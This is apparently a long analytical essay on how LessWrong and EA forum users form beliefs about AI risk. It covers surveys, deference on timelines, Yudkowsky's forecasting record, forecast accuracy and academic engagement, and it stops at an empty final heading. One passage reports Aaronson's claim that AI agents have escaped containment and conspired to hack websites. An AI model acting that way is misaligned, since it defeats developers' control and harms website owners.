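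The views of AI researchers and safety researchers also overlap. According to Field, roughly 40 percent of AI Impacts' respondents gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10 percent chance. That is not far below the 58 percent of safety and strategy researchers who gave more than 10 percent to Bensinger's first question two years earlier. The questions differ, but a large minority of AI researchers evidently hold views on AI risk that would be unremarkable on LessWrong.

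Beliefs about timing are more uniform. The summit's organizers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. When guests were asked for the year by which AGI had a 50 percent chance of existing, the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In the 2023 LessWrong census, the middle half of respondents expected AI to match human experts at intellectual tasks between 2026 and 2035. One EA Forum user estimated from a chart that the corresponding range for respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey was about 2045 to some time after 2120.

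AI Impacts asked about full automation, which is harder to reach than the other two milestones, and its respondents answered before two years of rapid progress. These differences could explain much of the gap between the dates, but probably not why one range covers five years and another more than 75. Selection is a likely cause here too, since, as another commenter noted, people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety.

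The evidence supports a weaker version of the first claim for leaders. They agree that the danger is substantial and that AGI will probably arrive soon, but not on how large the danger is. There is much less evidence about ordinary readers. Neither the census results nor AE Studio's surveys give the probability that readers assign to an AI catastrophe, so they don't show whether skeptics are as rare among readers as they were at the summit.

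### Unfamiliarity and skepticism

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with technical terms may help explain why so many researchers doubt the danger. The survey asked participants how well they knew several such terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had either never heard of the term or only heard of it. According to the abstract, just 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

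People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with it. The causation could also run the other way, because people who think AI might destroy humanity have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who find the idea silly.

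Why skeptics doubt AI risk matters to a forum's readers because it affects how they should respond. Readers can discount the opinions of skeptics who are merely uninformed and send them an introduction. But an introduction will not help skeptics who stopped reading because they found the premises implausible, and their doubts deserve a reply.

The correlation accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers, which is too little to support a strong version of Field's explanation. Among participants who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29 percent still believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Even among those less familiar with the term, most did not hold this skeptical view.

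The safety researchers could account for much of even this weak correlation. They made up about 9 percent of the sample, and their average agreement that risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's. Suppose they also scored 2 points higher on familiarity, which Field measured from 0 to 4, and that the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.3. The standard deviation of the answers about risk was 1.19. Even if familiarity and belief were unrelated within each group, the sample as a whole would show a correlation of

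−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18

The familiarity figures are assumptions, but the calculation shows how a few people who chose safety as a career could create most of the pattern. Field could test this by repeating the analysis without these people.

Participants may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though most didn't know that term. A skeptic could also reverse Field's argument. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, which could suggest that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work. Neither inference is sound without evidence of whether the familiarity or the level of concern came first.

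Field's survey included an experiment in which participants rated the nine statements, read a short passage chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one on alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The fourth was a news article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

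Russell's clear explanation might have changed more minds if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, but this is weak evidence that it isn't. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so a simple comparison of two passages would reliably detect only a difference of about a full point on the five-point scale. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to become familiar with a literature.

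Surveys can at least avoid relying on vocabulary. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a question that set out Russell's argument for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, so participants could judge the reasoning without knowing the terms. To separate the two explanations, researchers could record what machine-learning students believe about AI risk before they meet the alignment literature, offer a randomly chosen half of them a full course on it, and survey everyone again a year later. If the course makes skeptics more worried, Field is largely right. If skeptics learn the terms and remain skeptical, or if the students who drop out mostly doubted the danger from the start, then existing beliefs determine who becomes familiar with the field.

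## Whom readers defer to, and how those forecasts fared

Surveys of beliefs about AI cannot distinguish people who worked out a view themselves from people who adopted someone else's. This matters especially for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level, because forum users often ask each other for dates and few have studied the question. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that users were treating one another's dates as independent judgments when all of them traced back to about ten people. If so, users would be too confident in their dates, and those who talked mostly to each other would settle on similar dates without good reason.

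### Whom users name

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong told Sam Clarke which people or sources they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. They could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated when advanced AI would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with that of the brain and other biological systems.

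Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone ranked lower. Respondents therefore named Cotra at least about four times as often as anyone outside these five. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

Some of the five also think alike. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, because their forecasts depend on similar assumptions, Yudkowsky in another with MIRI, and Kokotajlo in a third by himself. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular names on the list defer to people in these clusters. If so, there are even fewer independent sources than the answers indicate.

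The survey answers may also overstate how many users think for themselves. More people named themselves than Clarke had expected, perhaps because people on the forums admire having one's own view. One respondent later admitted to having probably been too eager to claim a view of their own. The respondent actually had a mixture of confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them, such as Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years, which had "trickled down".

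That comment also shows why readers who defer to the same few people can still disagree. In 2022, readers who deferred to Kokotajlo would have expected advanced AI before 2030, while those who deferred to Cotra would have expected it at least a decade later.

The 91 respondents volunteered after seeing a forum post, so they may not be typical users. The survey recorded the order of their choices but not how much weight each carried. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they must check someone else's view before it counts as independent. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, so it is unclear whether the same five people would rank highest today.

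Respondents seldom named AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. Clarke thought this was good, because many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting isn't their job. These are fair reasons to discount the surveys, but critics could also cite the result as an example of forum users preferring insiders to the wider field.

### The case for deferring

Nobody can check every argument about AI, and even people who try may do better by giving other people's conclusions a lot of weight. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes further, arguing that on almost any question your own conviction should count no more than that of one other equally capable person.

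His argument begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence about one of them. Adam is 80 percent sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent, and averaging their estimates this way over 10,000 such trees would produce smaller errors than favoring either person. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their abilities, so they should also say 60 percent. If Adam then raises his estimate because the leaves look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice, since he already considered them in reaching 80 percent.

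When someone else knows much more, Lewis recommends moving nearly all the way to their view, as you would trust an atomic clock over a sundial. Expert bias alone does not justify ignoring experts, because amateurs may have the same biases and less knowledge. Forum users who think machine-learning researchers play down the danger to protect their careers would therefore have to show that their own judgment is less distorted. Lewis thinks that people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong make bold guesses that succeed more often than chance but still fail most of the time.

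This advice is hard to apply when two groups can both claim to be the experts. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Explosives experts would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He also notes that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, possibly because believers are more likely to choose that specialty.

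On AI risk, machine-learning researchers know how the systems work. Alignment researchers have spent more time on how those systems could cause a catastrophe, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Lewis suggests checking which way people move when the two groups talk. For example, if explosives experts disagreed with physicists but were convinced after meeting them, an outsider should side with the physicists.

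### The costs of deferring and a partial remedy

Lewis accepts that deference can lead to double-counting, as when seven matching estimates in a group of ten came from one person. It can also leave a community without new ideas. If everyone adopted the consensus, nobody would look for evidence against it, and the experts' mistakes would go uncorrected.

Lewis's remedy is to keep two probabilities. The probability "by my lights" is the independent impression, and the probability "all things considered" also takes account of what other people think. Adam, for example, can say that the tree is 80 percent likely to be an oak by his lights, but 60 percent all things considered. Lewis recommends making the first number public, because other people can combine it with their own without counting anyone's opinion twice. The second is mostly for making one's own decisions.

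A researcher can then pursue an idea while admitting that it will probably fail. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach his own conclusions about economic models but thinks that anyone setting policy should follow the consensus. On the forums, a skeptic could argue that AI risk is 1 percent, or a worried user that it is 60 percent, without claiming to be certain that everyone else is wrong.

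Clarke advises people who haven't formed their own view to say whose they are using. For example, they might say that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and aren't sure they accept its assumptions.

Both remedies require people to know where their beliefs came from, and one commenter on Clarke's post argued that they often don't. If someone you admire says AI is ten years away and gives technical reasons, you may think you have assessed the reasons when you have mostly trusted the speaker. The speaker may also not know the best counterarguments, or may not mention them.

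Another commenter described "anti-deference", or rejecting a view because of who holds it. When a prominent skeptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says current methods can't lead to AGI, readers who don't take him seriously may become more confident that AGI is near. Separating the two probabilities doesn't prevent this, because these readers can sincerely report the resulting probability as an independent impression.

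### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

People who defer to an authority need to know how reliable that authority is. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's past claims in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel agreed that the danger deserved extremely serious attention, but he thought that new members of the community in particular were giving Yudkowsky's estimate too much weight.

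| Yudkowsky's claim | Period | Garfinkel's assessment in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | 1999 | Wrong |
| His own small team will build AI that surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| A small team with little computing power could build an AI that rewrites itself and soon takes over the world | 2008 | Very likely wrong, since progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |
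| The early arguments for an AI catastrophe are close to decisive | By the early 2010s | Overconfident, since the arguments had large gaps |
| Theorems about rational choice support the case that AI is dangerous | Mid-2010s | Overconfident, since later critics found that they imply little about how AI will behave |

Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken this record into account. Garfinkel concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

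Only the first two rows show clear failures, and Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first forecast. Whether the rest count as failures depends on Garfinkel's view of arguments that were still in dispute. Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also put the chance that he would later want to correct something in the post at about 50 percent.

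In reflections added after the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that his post had not properly supported its main conclusion, because he had not weighed Yudkowsky's failures against his early insight into AI risk. He also said he should have explained that he had picked the first examples that came to mind, and that he might drop the one about rational choice. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record showed a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. He also thought that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of it, since pioneers can become attached to their theories.

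Garfinkel offered one piece of evidence that people defer to Yudkowsky. The LessWrong post in which Yudkowsky told readers to "die with dignity" caused a big reaction, although it contained no significant new arguments. Garfinkel could not imagine the same post having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. His claim is plausible, but he had no measurements, and some readers may have been reacting to the tone. Readers may also have had good reason to take notice when someone who had studied the problem for so long lost hope.

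Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, made the most detailed objection. He agreed that many people relied too heavily on Yudkowsky's views, but downvoted the post because he thought its claims were too strong and its method was bad. He argued that most people in the field have no embarrassing forecasts because they never made bold ones, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original work. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky was exceptionally good at finding such ideas. Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without giving unusually accurate probabilities.

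Ngo considered it much stronger evidence that the effective altruism community had moved a long way toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. But if members moved partly because they deferred to him, their agreement is only weak evidence that he was right.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued with Ngo about whether exact probabilities matter. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. If that were right, preventing a deadly pandemic would affect humanity's long-term survival in only one of 10,000 futures. At 50 percent, it could matter in 5,000, so a funder who switched from the first estimate to the second would value the same work 5,000 times as highly.

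Ngo answered that funders should give each serious worldview a share of their resources and spend it as that worldview recommends, rather than adopt anyone's probabilities question by question. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but pointed out that someone still has to set the shares. Cutting Yudkowsky's share from 50 to 30 percent would redirect a fifth of the budget, and his track record is relevant to that decision.

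Ngo also noticed a problem with Lewis's remedy, which is for authors to publish their independent impressions. These are usually more extreme than overall views because they leave out the opinions of people who disagree, so an author who publishes them will tend to have more spectacular failures than one who publishes only a cautious average. Readers who then defer to the cautious author are following someone who was already following others. A fair comparison would score the same type of probability for everyone, using forecasts chosen by a fixed rule, which neither Garfinkel nor his critics attempted.

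### Who underestimated AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a wider record of forecasts, which depends less on one person's choice of examples. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

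| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Someone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all four results, so together they are closer to a single observation, which favors the specialists' view of AI by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for the four results would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent.

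The specialists may also have done better on AI because specialists expect their own subject to advance quickly. Climate technology specialists wrongly expected fast progress in theirs, predicting that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple forecast of no change.

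More recent forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. AI company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly. Developments they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

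| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
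| Superforecasters: combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: first AI solution to an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last prediction, the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, was about 28 years too late. Forum users who gave little weight to such surveys avoided a large error. But Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers organization 80,000 Hours, also did badly on this question, having put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

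AI 2027 is a closer test than Todd's groups, none of which consists of forum readers. Kokotajlo and several colleagues published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. It depicts AI taking over programmers' work and then advancing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, during 2027. Kokotajlo was among the five people Clarke's respondents named most often, and he is one of LessWrong's highest-scoring users.

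Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. The AI company with the highest revenue was earning about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best model scored 74.5 percent in mid-2025, well short of the 85 percent they had predicted. A July 2026 update raised the estimate of overall pace to about 75 percent, and Todd estimates 70 to 90 percent.

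The authors graded their own work by averaging over categories, though averaging over individual predictions would have given them a higher score in February, 75 percent. The scenario was still too fast, but Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed because most others were too slow by a wider margin.

A fair assessment of the forums has to count Cotra's forecast as well as Kokotajlo's. In 2022 Clarke's respondents named Cotra at least twice as often as Kokotajlo, but progress since then fits her dates of 2040 or 2050 less well than it fits his. The advanced AI they were forecasting has not arrived, so neither has been proved right. Still, the comparison suggests that forum users who deferred did not favor the most dramatic forecast available, and would have been closer to events so far if they had.

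### Changes of mind in late 2026

Some people who expected slower progress have changed their minds. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. For a year and a half he had argued that AI models were less useful because of their limited ability to learn on the job, as he recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

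Patel has published his reasons, including AI's rapid progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers, so readers can judge them without deferring to him. But his change of mind was not entirely independent of the community, since he thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, for working with him on significant parts of the essay.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a similar shift in academics' reasons for doubt. He writes that twenty years ago, even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed by AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, and by AI solving major mathematical problems. He says both have now happened, and he criticizes people who respond by choosing a new threshold. Aaronson is reconstructing his colleagues' views and doesn't quote any forecasts they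 wrote down.

Aaronson's colleagues were at least right to find it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning, which is close to the scenario Yudkowsky defended in 2008. The warnings came first, from large companies with enormous computing resources. If Patel is right that automating AI research will compress years of progress into one, Yudkowsky will have been partly right about a sudden acceleration, but wrong about who would cause it and by what means.

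Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would accelerate its own development and surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that their difference was not huge, and that even the lower probability called for serious planning.

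### Speed and danger

People who correctly predicted fast progress deserve more trust on how fast AI will advance next. Their success is much weaker evidence about whether alignment is hard or catastrophe is likely. Someone could have predicted every result in the tables above by extending trends in computing power, without any opinion on whether the resulting systems would obey their developers.

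The 2022 tournament provides the only direct evidence on whether accurate forecasters are more or less worried about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and the probabilities they gave to various long-term risks. The accuracy scores also covered questions on climate technology and weapons, so this result doesn't rule out a connection between accuracy about AI progress in particular and worry about AI.

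The speed of AI progress affects danger indirectly. If researchers need ten more years to learn how to align very capable systems, it matters a great deal whether those systems arrive in three years or twenty. But that argument assumes that alignment is difficult, which a forecaster's record on benchmarks can't establish. Some of the events Aaronson lists are more relevant. When agents escape containment, that is evidence that developers don't fully control them, though it doesn't establish how likely a future loss of control is to be catastrophic.

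Estimates of the danger remain far apart even among people who accept that progress is fast. Christiano gave a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Experts cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent. Kokotajlo and Erdil found that, besides dates, they disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat the people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice.

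## Why skeptical machine-learning researchers rarely take part

The claim that skeptical machine-learning researchers seldom write on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum rests mostly on testimony. Critics take it for granted, and the people who argue about the reasons give no count of the forums' authors by employer, publication record or opinion of AI risk.

The closest thing to a count is a tally Rohin Shah made in 2019. He looked through about 20 recent Alignment Forum posts and judged that all of them, except newsletters and a retrospective, came from one viewpoint, which he did not share. The sample was small. Even if a seventh of all posts had come from other viewpoints, a random 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Shah was also sorting posts by their approach to alignment, so his tally doesn't show how many authors doubted the danger from AI.

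In *Why don't most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?*, a LessWrong user reports that their girlfriend had just returned from a major machine-learning conference, where she judged that less than one-eighteenth of the content concerned safety. Nobody there mentioned LessWrong or Yudkowsky, even to criticize them. This second-hand account covers only one conference, but it suggests that many skeptics may be absent from the forums because they have hardly heard of them, rather than by choice.

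To count skeptical participants properly, someone could match a year's forum authors against the author lists of the main machine-learning conferences and ask each match for a probability of catastrophe, though pseudonyms would make the matching harder. If low estimates were much rarer among these researchers than among AI Impacts' survey respondents, that would show that skeptics are underrepresented.

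Many people who work on alignment also rarely take part. In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (Dai, 2019), the longtime LessWrong user Wei Dai described a retreat with many alignment researchers, the vast majority of whom posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Dai had not asked them why, but guessed at reasons such as harsh criticism, downvotes and the risk of leaving a public record of being wrong. An explanation of the skeptics' absence therefore has to show why they would stay away more than researchers who are worried about AI risk do.

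### Shah's "viewpoint X"

Shah replied to Dai that the forums' readers mostly worked from assumptions about AI safety that he didn't share. He first called these "the MIRI viewpoint" and then, because that wasn't quite right, "viewpoint X". He associated it with:

- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent AI
- a strong focus on utility functions, which describe an agent's goals by giving every outcome a number
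- a demand that any idea connect, by a series of logical steps, to a full solution
- a preference for exact precision over robustness to errors, as if alignment were a scientific problem and not an engineering one
- a "security mindset", the habit of looking for every way a system could fail

Shah disagreed most with the emphasis on precision and on utility functions, and found the rest reasonable in moderation. None of these features strongly discouraged him from taking part, and the lack of people who thought as he did discouraged him more. He expected to get little from critical comments by people with viewpoint X, but knew he would feel obliged to answer them. He thought the problem was probably worse for other safety researchers with a machine-learning focus.

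Dai asked whether the viewpoint showed in the votes, the posts or the replies, and Shah said all three. For votes, he cited his own series on value learning, the problem of getting an AI to learn what people want. He wrote the first two chapters to help readers with viewpoint X understand the thinking behind the third, which contained the view he most wanted to convey. The third chapter earned less karma than the second chapter and most of the first.

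Readers drop out of any long series, which could explain why the third chapter did poorly, but not why some posts in the first chapter did worse than their neighbors. Those posts were about misspecification (mistaken assumptions in the model an AI uses to infer people's values), and Shah counted them as a poor fit with viewpoint X too. This pattern is some evidence that readers reward what fits their assumptions. But readers may have found these posts duller or harder, and Shah had no equally good posts from viewpoint X to compare them with.

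Shah also stressed the effort of writing. He and the researcher who posts as TurnTrout had once moved a public discussion to private messages, and Shah estimated that they reached the same level of understanding about five times as fast, mainly because they could reply immediately. Privacy also helped, because on the forum he felt he had to justify each point for onlookers. But newcomers could learn nothing from the private conversation, and Shah doubted that he would understand it himself two months later, though he did post a summary.

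Dai replied that many MIRI researchers seemed either to have stopped requiring that every idea lead to a full solution or never to have required it, and found it scary that almost nobody knew how their current work connected to such a solution. Dai suggested recruiting researchers with other viewpoints, or giving them a separate online space where people like Dai could listen in. Shah thought recruits would make the forum more attractive to him, but productive discussion might still be hard. He already talked to people who shared his view, many of them at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He also knew of machine-learning researchers who cared about safety but deliberately ignored viewpoint X because engaging with it seemed unproductive.

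Shah said he would keep posting, and he was still taking part three years later, when he discussed Yudkowsky with Ngo in 2022. Everyone else who answered Dai also used the site at least enough to reply. The thread therefore shows what discourages people who still visit, but it is only weak evidence of why others never come.

One of those researchers mostly stayed out of discussions because they did not want karma votes to pull their research taste toward the LessWrong average. They thought the field needed more people who found their own way into alignment. They had also read the Alignment Forum's member list and thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field.

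### The dispute over Hadfield-Menell's work

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, made a sharper complaint on Twitter roughly a decade after co-writing a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The paper models a person and a robot that both try to satisfy the person's preferences, which only the person knows. *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic…* pieces together the five-day argument that followed his complaint.

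Hadfield-Menell meant CIRL as a language for describing alignment problems precisely. In his experience, people from LessWrong attacked it as a failed solution and showed little curiosity about its purpose. He guessed that at least four in five trained researchers who try to engage with LessWrong have similar experiences.

Habryka answered that the site had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought readers were responding to Stuart Russell, a better-known co-author who, in Habryka's view, had publicly presented CIRL as a solution. Habryka also searched the site for comments by Hadfield-Menell correcting the misreading and found none. Hadfield-Menell agreed that he had never posted there. His frustrating conversations had been at conferences and workshops, and he had seen enough to decide that posting would be exhausting.

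Lawrence Chan, who knew the work from inside CHAI, thought both men had a point. Chan guessed the typical LessWrong commenter had not read the paper. But some people at CHAI had also misunderstood CIRL, and Chan called the share of academic reviewers who understood such work "embarrassingly low". Chan thought spending about 25 hours applying CIRL to LessWrong users' own proposals could have improved the discussion a lot.

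Habryka's figures rule out neglect of CIRL, but people can write 500 comments about an idea without addressing what one of its inventors meant by it. Counting only mentions of academic work would make CIRL look like a success. Hadfield-Menell's account is better evidence of LessWrong's reputation among academics than of how its users would have treated him in a comment section.

Shah and Hadfield-Menell both chose to work on AI safety, so neither is a skeptic in the sense used here. The closest case is an economist Hadfield-Menell described but did not name. The economist had posted a theoretical paper on LessWrong that readers could take to mean that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky thought. Readers kept objecting that the paper's assumptions were false, though it was meant to work out what would follow if they were true. The economist asked Hadfield-Menell what the point of engaging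 was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again. Habryka could not check the story without a link to the post. He suspected it was misleading because he considers LessWrong unusually good at separating an argument's logic from its premises.

### Avoidance in both directions

Ford's point that unsubstantiated claims had made some academics lose respect for LessWrong came from a comment Krueger wrote on the site. Transformer lists "AIs will be 'rational agents'" as one of these claims. Krueger thought many of these arguments contained important intuitions, which careful formal work could rescue. A user replied that people have to sketch ideas before they can formalize them, and that improving the site's own thinking matters more than whether it looks foolish to outsiders.

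Alignment researchers outside universities also avoid academic venues. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) describes how Krueger urged some of them to write up their work for machine-learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. He called this a "brief, stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so it doesn't show how common each reason is.

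Krueger also suggested, cynically, that researchers who don't publish are protected from competition, because people who want to work on their topic must come to them, and nobody more skilled arrives to prove them wrong. One reader found it much more plausible that these researchers exaggerate the burden of publishing, which is a boring process, or that the burden really is too great. Another pointed out that anyone can read the Alignment Forum, whereas journals often charge for access.

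A researcher who writes about neuroscience and alignment defended not publishing. The researcher thought that preparing a conference paper would, for some projects, at least halve the time left for research. People who had published journal articles had also told the researcher that probably nobody except close collaborators and referees had ever read their papers as carefully as the researcher had. A critic replied that people can easily mistake duplicate work for progress, whereas reviewers would quickly recognize the duplication. One outsider, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Publish or perish*, saw this happening in posts that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as if the idea were new.

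These habits reinforce each other. Machine-learning researchers have little reason to visit the forum where alignment work appears if they never see such work at their own conferences. Alignment researchers who never submit to those conferences also miss the reviewers most likely to doubt their premises.

### Putting the arguments to researchers directly

Two studies from 2022 avoided the problem that forum visitors are self-selected by taking the arguments directly to machine-learning researchers. Opinion has changed a great deal since then, but the studies still help explain why skeptics might lose interest.

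In February and March of that year, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them selected at random from people with submissions to two leading conferences. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and the researcher responded. Participants disagreed about whether the alignment argument was valid, and 22 percent thought humanity would never develop AGI. Of those who expected it, only 32 percent mentioned a date within 50 years.

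*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51 percent of respondents said five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Reading a short passage had no clear effect in Field's survey, so a long conversation may do more. But respondents judged the effect themselves, a lasting effect need not mean greater worry, and there was no comparison group. The people who agreed to talk for an hour were probably also more open to the subject than those who declined.

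Gates and Collin Burns then tested which introductions to AI safety appealed to researchers. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, they report asking roughly 28 randomly selected conference authors to rate eight articles and talks on seven-point scales. The table ranks them, with 1 the highest and a range for near-ties.

| Article or talk | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
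|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 6–7 | not reported | 4–7 |
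| Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Cotra and Christiano were among the five people forum users deferred to most on timelines that same year, but outsiders ranked their introductions near the bottom. Gates and Burns considered the three lowest-ranked items great and noted that effective altruists liked them. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers. The last request suggests that outsiders also judge arguments partly by who makes them, although being a machine-learning researcher didn't help Christiano much.

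The ratings don't show which texts change minds. As one commenter pointed out, the better-liked pieces tended to argue less directly for existential risk, so researchers may have preferred them because there was less in them to disagree with. The same people rated all eight pieces in a set order, so an early one could have affected their response to later ones. One of the pieces was Gates's own talk. With only 28 raters, small differences in rank mean little, but Steinhardt's first place and Carlsmith's low position were consistent across the scales.

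### Comparing the explanations

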